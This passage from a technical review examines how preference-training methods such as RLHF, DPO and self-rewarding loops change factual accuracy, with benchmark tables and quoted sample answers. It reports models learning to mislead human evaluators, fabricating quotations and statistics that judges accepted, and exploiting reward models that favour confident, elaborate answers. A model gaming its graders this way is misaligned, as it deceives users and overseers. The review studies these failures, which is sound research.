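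A confident tone made factual errors even harder to find. In a second experiment, the models received hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6% of those they checked. For the unsure answers the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%, and for answers with no instruction about tone, 4.3% and 20.3%.

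Even if every reported error was real, the crowdworkers caught only about 9% of the flawed authoritative answers, 21% of the ordinary ones and 57% of the unsure ones. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only some of the answers. At $d = 0.09$, fabrication no longer has an advantage only if the penalty for a noticed error is more than eleven times the bonus for the detail. At $d = 0.57$, a penalty of less than twice the bonus is enough.

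Raters also gave assertive texts higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although good texts may seem more assertive because they are good. They also preferred longer texts, up to the length at which the texts became repetitive.

Reward models learn from ratings like these. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer factual questions and then plant errors in copies of its answers. After human annotators confirmed that the originals were right and the copies wrong, 183 questions remained. Each answer came in three styles: a summary of about 40 tokens, a detailed version roughly ten times as long, and a detailed version with headings and bold type. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best overall score on the benchmark, preferred the correct answer 80% of the time when both answers had the same style. This rose to 95% when the correct answer had the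 more elaborate style and fell to 34%, below the 50% expected by chance, when the false answer did.

In one of their examples, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to the false sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that 0.18 lead over the correct explanation means the false one would be preferred only 54% of the time. But a training loop that always picks the highest-scoring answer ignores the size of the lead, and would train the model towards the false explanation.

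The bias towards elaborate answers is common but not universal. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO-trained chat model that Liu and colleagues also tested as a judge, slightly favours brevity. It picked the correct answer 80% of the time when the false answer was more elaborate, and 73% of the time when the correct answer was more elaborate.

Language models that grade with written instructions, as in self-rewarding, also miss many errors. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, collected answers by GPT-4-turbo and made 1,884 damaged copies, 483 of them with factual damage. They swapped one name for another, changed 1987 to 1887, negated a true statement or deleted an essential one. Across all kinds of damage, five widely used judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. They did better when given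 a reference answer, which a helpfulness judge does not have. Some judges described the error correctly in their explanation but left the score unchanged, and in training only the score decides which answer wins.

All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are stronger but still relatively weak on facts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists factuality, mathematics and following precise instructions as the three areas where the top reward models of its time did worst. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges saw an answer together with the reasoning that led to it. Inserting factual statements that broke the flow of the reasoning made almost every judge less likely to accept the answer. The judges had evidently been giving answers some credit for smooth reasoning, whether or not the answers were true. Weaker judges were the easiest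 to mislead, while stronger ones were more selective.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A judge that misses some errors at first may miss more once a model has trained against it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older method that uses a separate reward model. Their main task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. Llama 2 7B had to choose an answer and argue for it. One run used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. Another used a reward model trained on human ratings of similar arguments.

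Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the answers. They had the passage, three minutes per question and a bonus for correct verdicts. They approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after it was trained on the Chatbot Arena reward, although the answers were hardly more often correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before and 70.2% after. With the other reward model, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For a coding model rewarded for passing two simple tests per program, acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

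In the Chatbot Arena run, the detection rate $d$ fell from 53% to 30%. The calculations in the previous section held $d$ fixed for each kind of error. If $d$ falls during training, a penalty that was large enough to suppress fabrication at the start can become too small later.

About three quarters of the evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. Carelessness alone does not explain this, since the evaluators used the full three minutes for both models. The model had also fabricated evidence before training, but those fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it supported a wrong answer with invented quotations and economic statistics, and one evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing with it.

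Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. Correctness then improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators given more than three minutes might have been misled less often. The training was online, so it consisted of many very short rounds, but the researchers tested the models only before and after training.

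### One self-rewarding round, counted claim by claim

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) came closest to a controlled test of the question in *FLAME*. They took Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on human-written answers, and trained it for one round with the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, using 20,000 new prompts. An automatic checker then counted correct and erroneous claims in biographies of 183 people and in answers to 241 fact-seeking questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from the FAVA dataset.

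After the round, a GPT-4 evaluator preferred the new model's answers to the old one's on 72.9% of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a large improvement by the usual standard. The new model's biographies were more detailed but less accurate. Correct claims per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but errors rose from 26.8 to 35.0, and the FActScore fell from 44.7 to 42.3.

The biographies also grew 22% longer. At the old error rate, the new number of claims would have produced about 33.3 errors, so the added length accounts for about four fifths of the increase in errors. The rest reflects a higher error rate.

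On the AlpacaEval questions, the FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6. Errors per answer increased from 29.0 to 34.6, but correct claims increased faster, from 16.7 to 22.9. On FAVA, the FActScore fell from 54.4 to 52.9, even though correct claims per answer rose from 21.2 to 28.1 and errors only from 25.8 to 26.8. Across all FAVA claims pooled together, precision rose from 45% to 51%. FActScore gives every answer equal weight, so it can fall if long answers gain many correct claims while short ones get worse.

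Length alone does not explain these differences, since answers to the AlpacaEval questions grew by 64% and those to the FAVA prompts by 69%, far more than the biographies, but their errors grew by less. Of the net additional claims, about 30% were correct in the biographies, 53% in the AlpacaEval answers and 87% in the FAVA answers. This is probably because a model can expand on the history of coffee from general knowledge, but soon runs out of facts about a minor actor, which fits the finding of Zhao and colleagues that a model uses up its reliable facts first. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the old model wrote a short biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, while the new one wrote a detailed biography with many errors. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, all their models were mostly right.

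### Adding pairs that reward factuality

Lin and colleagues then tried to fix the round by adding a second judge that scores factual precision against retrieved documents. On prompts that call for facts, they used the answer with the highest precision as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. They dropped pairs whose helpfulness scores differed by more than half a point, so that the remaining pairs would mainly teach accuracy.

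They also changed the fine-tuning stage in some runs. For factual prompts, they replaced the human-written answers with answers by the pretrained model itself.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Biographies: correct / erroneous claims | FActScore: biographies | FActScore: AlpacaEval questions | FActScore: FAVA | Win rate against the standard round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
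| + helpfulness pairs (the standard round) | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| + factuality pairs only | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
| + both kinds of pair | 23.7 / 30.3 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuned partly on its own answers | 19.9 / 19.5 | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1% |
| + helpfulness pairs | 24.0 / 28.7 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| + both kinds of pair | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |

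Among the models that started from human answers, training on factuality pairs alone gave the most accurate answers but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. In the biographies, it removed some correct claims along with the errors. Mixing in the helpfulness pairs restored the win rate but reduced accuracy somewhat.

The last row shows the full recipe. It is a strict improvement over the standard round in the sense of Tian and colleagues, with more correct claims and fewer errors in the biographies, at a similar win rate. But its biographies were less accurate than those of its starting point, three rows from the bottom of the table. Errors per biography rose from 19.5 to 28.5, almost exactly as they did with helpfulness pairs alone, and the FActScore fell by 1.6 points. The factuality pairs did help on the AlpacaEval questions and FAVA, where the full recipe ended with fewer errors than it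 began with.

Using every sufficiently different pair of answers instead of just the best and worst made almost no difference, and neither did adding the two judges' scores together. But when the researchers had the model select which sentences needed checking, errors per biography rose from 30.3 to 36.8, more than in the standard round. They attribute this to mistakes by the classifier, which made the factuality scores noisier.

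### When better examples make a worse model

Before the 70B experiments, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot with Llama 2 7B in which factuality was the only goal. The model wrote biographies, with 500 people used for training and 183 for testing. The pretrained model's biographies were far more accurate when it had retrieved documents to draw on, so those biographies seemed the obvious training examples.

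| Llama 2 7B | Preferred text | Rejected text | FActScore | Correct / erroneous claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieval | – | – | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned | Own biographies | – | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned | Retrieval-assisted biographies | – | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | Own biographies with high FActScore | Own biographies with low FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
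| DPO | Retrieval-assisted biographies | Own biographies | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

DPO with the retrieval-assisted biographies as winners produced the worst model, with a FActScore of 23.5 and 59% more errors than the pretrained model. Training on the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, improved on the starting model, even though the winners were less accurate than the retrieval-assisted ones.

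Lin and colleagues propose that this happens because the retrieved facts are unfamiliar to the model. Suppose a retrieved page mentions that a minor composer studied in Leipzig. The training example contains the claim but not the page. A model that has never come across the fact cannot recall it, so it learns to name a place of study whether or not it knows one. When asked about another composer, it names a city even if it doesn't know where that composer studied. The model's own biographies carry less of this risk because it can already produce most of their true claims unaided.

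The same account would explain why ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy in the 70B model. The pretrained model had a FActScore of 53.1 with five example biographies in its prompt. After fine-tuning on human answers, which also contain facts the model may not know, it scored 44.7, a larger drop than the DPO round caused. Lin and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Kang and colleagues, who found that models tend to hallucinate on unfamiliar questions and sought to fix this by teaching them to abstain or give less detail in those cases.

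However, the pilot does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts. Retrieval-assisted biographies probably also differ from unaided ones in wording and structure, and DPO can widen the gap between winner and loser by learning these differences. DPO can also shift probability to answers that no judge has scored, and that risk seems greater when the winners come from outside the model. Fine-tuning avoids these complications because it uses no rejected answers, and with fine-tuning the retrieval-assisted text lowered the FActScore by only 2.2 points compared with the model's own text. Unfamiliar facts may well do harm, but the drop to 23.5 probably had other causes too.

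### An independent repetition

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt the 70B experiment from its published description. The original judges were not public, so the team used the fine-tuned model itself as the helpfulness judge and an open model as the fact checker. The changes in their scores over the round are comparable with the original ones, though the absolute scores are not.

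| Change in FActScore after one round on helpfulness pairs | Biographies | AlpacaEval questions | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, from human answers | −2.4 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, partly from own answers | −3.2 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Amatya and colleagues, from human answers | −2.3 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

Accuracy on biographies fell by a similar amount every time. The rise in accuracy on the AlpacaEval questions did not recur. Correct claims had grown faster than incorrect ones, but the number of errors had not fallen, so it is best not to rely on that result.

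These differences are small. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, and when they scored one model twice on 64 prompts with a related measure, the results differed by 1.5 points. A single drop of 2.4 points could therefore be partly noise, but three drops in a row are harder to explain that way. So is the rise in errors per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, which is large compared with the change in the score.

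In the repetition, the full recipe again beat the standard round on biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. Its win rate against the standard round was 37.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original paper, so this time the recipe improved accuracy but reduced helpfulness. The use of substitute judges may partly explain the difference.

Under the unfamiliar-knowledge explanation, human-written answers do harm by introducing facts the model doesn't know, so replacing them with the model's own answers should help. This change raised the biography score by 4.8 points in the original experiment and by 0.7 in the repetition. Amatya and colleagues cite three other studies in support of training on a model's own fresh answers. They attribute the harm from outside text to a mismatch between that text and what the model would write, which is a broader cause than unfamiliar facts. The advice to train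 on the model's own output is therefore better supported than Lin and colleagues' explanation for it.

### Common misconceptions

Biographies test for invented details, while the best-known controlled result on misconceptions comes from *More RLHF, More Trust?* by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024). They used four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and about 100,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, an online reinforcement learning method that optimized against a reward model.

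On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by 25% on average across the models and both methods. Most of the loss came from the fine-tuning stage, as in the 70B biographies. The training did improve the models on the subject of the comparisons. The share of morally wrong actions they failed to recognise as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO.

The earlier work that Kalai and colleagues cite suggests the opposite, that misconceptions decrease. Lin and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA are ambiguous. After the standard round, one measure of word overlap with the reference answers improved from 0.20 to 0.54, while another dropped from 0.37 to 0.03. The researchers suspect that the longer answers caused this difference.

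Model size may explain some of the conflict. Random guessing among four or five options is right 20 to 25% of the time, and models this small may have started too close to that level for their accuracy to drop much. The judge also matters. The reward model in the PPO runs agreed with human preferences only 69% of the time, and neither it nor the dataset was designed for factual accuracy.

### What one round leaves open

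Measurements before and after a single round show a change but not a trend, so they are consistent with different outcomes in later rounds. If the biographies in Lin and colleagues' experiment kept changing at the first round's rate, they would contain about 33 correct claims and 60 errors after three rounds, and precision would fall from 44% to 36%. If they stopped growing after the first round and nothing else changed, precision would stay at 41%.

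The second possibility deserves some weight because the first round differs from later ones. The model starts the first round writing fairly short answers, like its human-written examples, and ends it writing much longer ones. Part of that change may happen only once. Wang and colleagues also observed that the preferred and rejected answers become more similar in later rounds, which weakens the training signal.

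Other effects could make later rounds worse. In self-rewarding, both the judge and the answers it grades change in the second round. The results of Wen and colleagues also suggest that wrong answers become harder to catch once a model has been trained for approval. A good first round doesn't guarantee good later rounds, as the worked example with obvious and subtle fabrications shows.

Measurement noise can hide even the effect of a single round. When repeat measurements differ by 1.5 points, an experimenter could easily miss a loss of one point per round, which would add up to ten points over ten rounds.

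## Multi-round runs with helpfulness judges

Only a run with several rounds, and a measurement after each, can show whether factual errors keep accumulating or level off. Five published runs nearly meet this standard. They report scores for every round, but the longest has four rounds, and none counts the true and false claims in long answers. Their evidence on accuracy comes from a few sample answers and from short-answer and multiple-choice tests, which can miss most of the factual errors in a biography.

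### Two self-rewarding rounds

Yuan and colleagues count three model iterations, but the first, $M_1$, had only supervised fine-tuning, so the run contains two rounds of preference training.

| | Llama 2 70B | $M_1$ (fine-tuned) | $M_2$ (one round) | $M_3$ (two rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Mean answer length (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
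| Natural Questions | 25.30 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU | 68.90 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.20 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.40 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| OpenBookQA | 60.20 | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 |

The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. It doubled over the two rounds, and the answers more than doubled in length. Over the same period, the model's score on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, fell 3.6 points but stayed well above the pretrained model's. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA test school science.

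The drop on Natural Questions could reflect lost knowledge, a change in how the model words its answers, or noise. On the standard test set of 3,610 questions, the sampling error of each score would be about 0.8 points. The 1.2 points lost in the second round could therefore be chance, but noise is unlikely to explain all of the 3.6 points lost over both rounds.

The wording of the replies is a more likely cause of the drop. Yuan and colleagues scored replies by exact match, which marks "Paris, the capital of France" wrong when the expected answer is "Paris". Supervised fine-tuning on fewer than 5,000 examples had raised the score by ten points. So few examples can hardly have taught the model the answers to a tenth of the questions, and must mostly have changed how it replied. If changing how the model replies can add ten points, it can also remove three or four, and the model kept getting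 wordier.

Lost knowledge explains the other scores less well. The MMLU score did not change. ARC-Easy fell by almost six points, but wordiness cannot be the direct cause because the test compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. OpenBookQA, which covers similar material and is scored in the same way, rose slightly. DPO on long, polished answers may have changed the probability the model assigns to short phrases, regardless of what it knows about science. The drop on Natural Questions is therefore probably real, and wording probably accounts for more of it than forgetting does. Regrading the replies with a more lenient rule would help settle this.

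Even a real drop need not mean more hallucination, because exact match scores both an invented name and "I don't know" as zero. A short-answer test also doesn't cover the extra text in longer answers, and $M_3$ wrote 1,460 more characters per answer than $M_1$. The loop had no outside source of facts, so the model had to draw the added text from what it already knew or make it up. If the number of errors per character stayed the same, errors per answer would have risen 2.3-fold. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use its existing knowledge, since win rates rose for most kinds of request but not for mathematics and logical reasoning.

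Every 200 training steps, the loop also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare the new version's answers with the previous version's on 253 validation prompts, and the results determined when training stopped. This may have filtered out badly deteriorated versions, so a loop that relied only on its own grades could do worse.

### Misconceptions, exam questions and arithmetic

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds, using a fixed outside reward model with 34 billion parameters as the judge. They penalised length from the second round on. Wu and colleagues also ran three rounds, with a much smaller judge, PairRM (0.4 billion parameters). They applied their SPPO method to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and on Mistral they compared it with DPO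 and a related method, IPO.

Each cell in the table gives the starting model's score, followed by the scores after rounds one, two and three.

| Run | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat, DPO with length penalty | 52.5 → 55.1 → 57.9 → 57.6 | 63.6 → 63.0 → 61.4 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 73.7 → 66.4 → 65.8 | 1,376 → 2,058 → 1,938 → 2,045 |
| Mistral, DPO | 66.9 → 68.4 → 67.8 → 67.9 | 59.2 → 59.4 → 59.0 → 59.0 | 41.9 → 40.3 → 40.0 → 32.3 | 1,676 → 1,723 → 2,028 → 2,189 |
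| Mistral, IPO | 66.9 → 68.6 → 66.3 → 67.1 | 59.2 → 59.0 → 59.7 → 59.6 | 41.9 → 43.8 → 39.2 → 37.5 | 1,676 → 1,693 → 2,660 → 2,760 |
| Mistral, SPPO | 66.9 → 69.4 → 69.6 → 70.0 | 59.2 → 58.8 → 58.7 → 58.5 | 41.9 → 43.8 → 44.4 → 42.7 | 1,676 → 1,855 → 2,019 → 2,163 |
| Llama 3, SPPO | 51.7 → 55.0 → 56.5 → 58.0 | 65.6 → 65.7 → 65.7 → 65.6 | 75.9 → 75.4 → 75.1 → 74.9 | 1,899 → 1,962 → 2,021 → 2,066 |

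TruthfulQA scores rose in all five runs, though by only 0.3 points under IPO. MMLU scores stayed within a point of their starting values except in the OpenChat run, where the score fell by two. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by one to ten points in four runs and rose slightly in the other.

These tests can disagree because they measure different things. Both groups used the versions from a public leaderboard. On TruthfulQA, a model scores by giving more probability to true answers than to popular false ones, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. It doesn't need to recall obscure facts. MMLU does require recall, but only enough to pick one of four options. On GSM8K, the model has to write out a series of calculations and reach the right number, so one mistake anywhere loses the point.

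The Llama 3 run is the clearest example of a model getting better at rejecting misconceptions without a measurable gain in knowledge. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 6.4 points, while its MMLU score ended where it began. Part of the TruthfulQA gain may reflect tone, because many of the benchmark's true options deny or qualify a popular belief, and a judge that gives higher scores to careful, corrective answers would push a model toward those options.

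It is hard to tell what caused the GSM8K drop in the OpenChat run, because nearly all of it came in the second round, when two things changed at once. The length penalty began, which might have cut short the model's calculations, and the training pairs switched from ready-made answers by other models to the model's own answers. Mistral's score fell even more under DPO without a length penalty, so such a drop can happen without one.

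The training loss can matter as much as the judge. Wu and colleagues gave DPO, IPO and SPPO the same prompts and the same judge, and the outcomes still differed. Write $a$ for the winner's change in log-probability relative to the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$, and $b$ for the loser's. For a single pair with a clear winner, the three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(a-b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = (a-b-1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(b+\tfrac12\big)^2$$

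DPO keeps widening the gap, while IPO aims for a gap of exactly 1. SPPO also sets a separate target for each answer, so that the winner becomes more probable and the loser less probable. If both answers lose probability, with $a=-1$ for the winner and $b=-2$ for the loser, the IPO loss is zero and the SPPO loss is 4.5. SPPO therefore discourages drift towards answers that no judge has scored. This may be why it did best on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, though each method had only one run, and SPPO had the lowest MMLU score of the three.

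In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 8B model for four rounds, with 30,000 prompts divided among them. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 32.64 before the first round and 32.79, 32.81, 32.81 and 32.85 after each round. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 28.95 to 30.54. Neither test shows a loss of knowledge, and the gains are small enough to be noise.

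Repeated rounds can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. In a separate safety experiment with a smaller model, Wang and colleagues used a scoring model that gives lower scores to safer answers. The average score fell from 6.37 to −11.38 over three rounds, but only to −4.18 when they used the same prompts without updating the opponent between rounds. They also found that keeping the original model as the reference throughout worked much worse than updating the reference. Developers therefore have a practical reason to update it, even though this loosens the constraint and, according to the theory, lets a judge's blind spots do more damage.

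### Sample answers from successive rounds

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds with a variant of SPPO. One of the paper's examples shows the model's answers to "What is Gremolata?" before training and after each round. The original model correctly described the mixture of lemon zest, garlic and parsley but wrongly placed its origin in Veneto. After one round it repeated the mistake, added the city of Padua, and derived the name from a supposed Venetian word, "grem". After two rounds it named no region and gave a different derivation of the name. After three it named Lombardy and Milan, the traditionally accepted origin.

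Huang and colleagues present this as a factual error that the training corrected. It illustrates well how one false detail can lead to others and then disappear, but it is only an anecdote. They chose the question and printed one answer per round, and because sampling is random, the original model might have said Milan on another attempt. The judge had no source to consult and may have preferred the last answer for its tidy lists. The recipe also changed, from twice as much parsley as lemon zest after two rounds to a "traditional" ratio of twice as much zest as parsley in the corrected answer. At most one of these ratios can be the traditional one, and nobody appears to have checked either.

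Wu and colleagues print two examples from their SPPO run on Mistral. One prompt includes a short text about the soap opera character Roman Brady that lists the actors who played him and their dates. All the answers reproduce the list correctly. After the third round, the model also mentions the character's romantic relationships and business dealings and writes that one actor "introduced new dimensions" to the role. These additions may be true, but the supplied text does not support them, so they are hallucinations under the definition for answers with a source.

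The other prompt contains a dialogue in which a Dr Timothy Burke appears in place of his father, Richard, and the prompt asks how the two are related. The original model called Richard the son. After one and two rounds, the model gave the right relationship. The answer after three rounds was the first to include the numerical code that the prompt had asked for, but it wrongly described the speaker as an outsider with no relation to Richard.

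### Growing answers and the attempts to shorten them

Longer answers are an obvious possible cause of the extra errors in these runs. Answers grew longer in every run in the table, and a longer answer has more room for false claims. In Lin and colleagues' single-round experiment, biographies became 22% longer and errors rose by 31%.

Repeated rounds can compound the growth in answer length. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found that in the first-round pairs from one such loop, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Training on these pairs lengthens the model's answers, and the next round then selects the longest of those answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, varied the number of rounds with the total number of training pairs fixed. More rounds with fewer pairs each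 gave better scores, but iterative training also made the length problem worse.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss makes answers longer. A model's own answers to a prompt are so similar that they are hard for the judge to rank, and DPO then widens the gap in probability between two answers that hardly differ in quality. After one round, Mistral 7B's answers averaged 2,198 characters when it trained on its own answers, compared with 1,623 when it trained on other models' answers ranked by the same judge.

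Liu and colleagues ran their loop with and without the length penalty:

| OpenChat-3.5 | Mean length (characters) | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

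The length-controlled win rate estimates how often GPT-4 would prefer the model's answers if length did not affect its choice. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests from users, and MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversations that a GPT-4 model grades out of 10. Without the penalty, the model won the most comparisons on AlpacaEval but ended below its starting score on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues describe its answers as repetitive and overcomplicated.

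One of Liu and colleagues' examples of such an answer explains, in a neat numbered list with bold headings, why the moon is visible by day. The list wrongly states that a full moon is "almost as luminous as the sun" (the sun is about 400,000 times brighter) and that the moon is always in the sky during the day. But the paper includes this answer to illustrate verbosity, and a single example cannot show that the rounds of training caused the errors.

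Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. At the start of a round, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of one half. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the new term equals 2 and the weight falls to 0.12. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88, about seven times as much.

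Chen and colleagues correct the data instead of the loss. They subtract a per-character penalty from the judge's score and tune the penalty until winners and losers have nearly the same average length. This changed the length gap in their first-round pairs from 1,031 characters to −21.

Shen and colleagues use a less direct method. They take the winner's log-probability under the reference model and subtract the loser's. The difference, $g$, is positive if the reference model already assigns the winner a higher probability. Their modified loss gives each pair an initial weight of $\sigma(\alpha\beta g)$, where $\alpha$ is a positive setting they add, so pairs count for more when the judge's choice is also the more probable text. Long texts usually have lower total probabilities than short ones, so pairs with a much longer winner lose weight. But pairs also lose weight when the judge prefers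 a true statement to which the model assigns a low probability, so the method could slow the correction of errors as well as the growth in length.

In some loops, answers stay concise without an explicit length penalty. When Wu and colleagues estimated each answer's chance of winning from two samples instead of five, Mistral's answers averaged 1,961 characters after three rounds instead of 2,163, and the length-controlled win rate was almost the same. In Huang and colleagues' runs, average length stayed within 7% of the starting model's. Their starting model already wrote about 2,100 characters per answer, and Llama 3's answers, which started at 1,899, grew by only 9%. Length grew most steeply in models that began with shorter answers, so some of the growth may be a one-time adjustment to what judges prefer. However, the unpenalised OpenChat run, with its 5,600-character answers, shows that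 this adjustment has no fixed end point.

### Whether shorter answers contain fewer errors

None of these experiments shows that controlling answer length controls factual errors. The most direct test would compare two runs that differ only in the length penalty by counting the true and false claims after each round. Liu and colleagues had two suitable runs but published TruthfulQA scores only for the one with the penalty. That run's five-point gain therefore cannot be attributed to shorter answers, especially since half of it came in the first round, before the penalty applied.

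The Mistral runs suggest that length alone does not determine benchmark scores. The final DPO and SPPO models gave responses of almost the same length, 2,189 and 2,163 characters, yet SPPO scored two points higher on TruthfulQA and ten points higher on GSM8K. But neither benchmark tests the open-ended answers that were growing longer, so this comparison provides little evidence about errors in long text.

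If a model states its reliable facts first, as the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests, a penalty that mainly removes the end of the text should remove more false claims than true ones. It would also reduce the number of errors by reducing the number of claims.

A length penalty, however, is the same for a correct paragraph and an invented one of equal length, so it may reduce detail along with errors. It also discourages expressions of uncertainty. The phrase "I'm not certain, but some sources suggest that" takes about ten tokens, and leaving it out makes an answer shorter and more assertive without making the claim any truer. A penalty could therefore produce shorter answers with fewer errors, but also fewer warnings about the errors that remain.

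### Judges that improve with the model

In self-rewarding, the model grades its own answers, so the judge changes as the model is trained. Yuan and colleagues took prompts with several human-ranked answers and measured how often the model put two answers in the same order as people had. Agreement rose from 78.7% for $M_1$ to 80.4% for $M_2$ and 81.7% for $M_3$, although the rounds that produced $M_2$ and $M_3$ added no new examples of grading. They suggest that the model grades better because it has become better at following instructions in general.

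The improvement is modest next to the effects of the original grading examples and the instructions. Before $M_1$ learned from the 1,630 examples, agreement was 65.1%. With different grading instructions, the same untrained judge's agreement was only 26.6%. A loop that started without the grading examples scored nearly everything a 4 and produced only 541 usable pairs in its first round and 429 in its second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run. Because the wording of the instructions matters this much, adding an explicit point for accuracy might affect the outcome more than an extra round does.

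A judge can agree more with human rankings without getting better at detecting factual errors. The people who ranked the test answers had preferences about clarity, tone and thoroughness, and a judge can gain three points of agreement by learning any of these. People also wrote the test answers, whereas during the training rounds the judge has to detect claims the model itself made up.

Huang and colleagues found that win rate depends little on a judge's factual accuracy. They trained the same language model against judges built on two different models and tested how well each judge could pick the correct answer from four options. The better result in each column is in bold.

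| Judge built on | Judge's factuality score | Length-controlled win rate after three rounds | Arena-Hard after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 47.6% | **44.8%** | **46.8%** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | **68.4%** | 41.9% | 44.7% |

The judge that was much worse at facts produced the model with the higher win rates, so a rising win rate is poor evidence that a judge can enforce accuracy. No one counted errors in the model's answers, so we don't know whether they were less accurate. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, the evaluator for AlpacaEval, with a human annotator, and the two agreed on 442 of 500 pairs. But the annotator was also choosing the answer they preferred, so this agreement doesn't show that the evaluator favored accurate answers.

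Shen and colleagues obtained a similar result with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had rated for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. They replaced GPT-4's ratings with rankings by PairRM, the much smaller judge, and trained on the same answers. The length-controlled win rate was 20.4% with GPT-4's ratings and 20.8% with PairRM's rankings. Any accuracy the model gained from the truthfulness ratings did not show up in the win rate.

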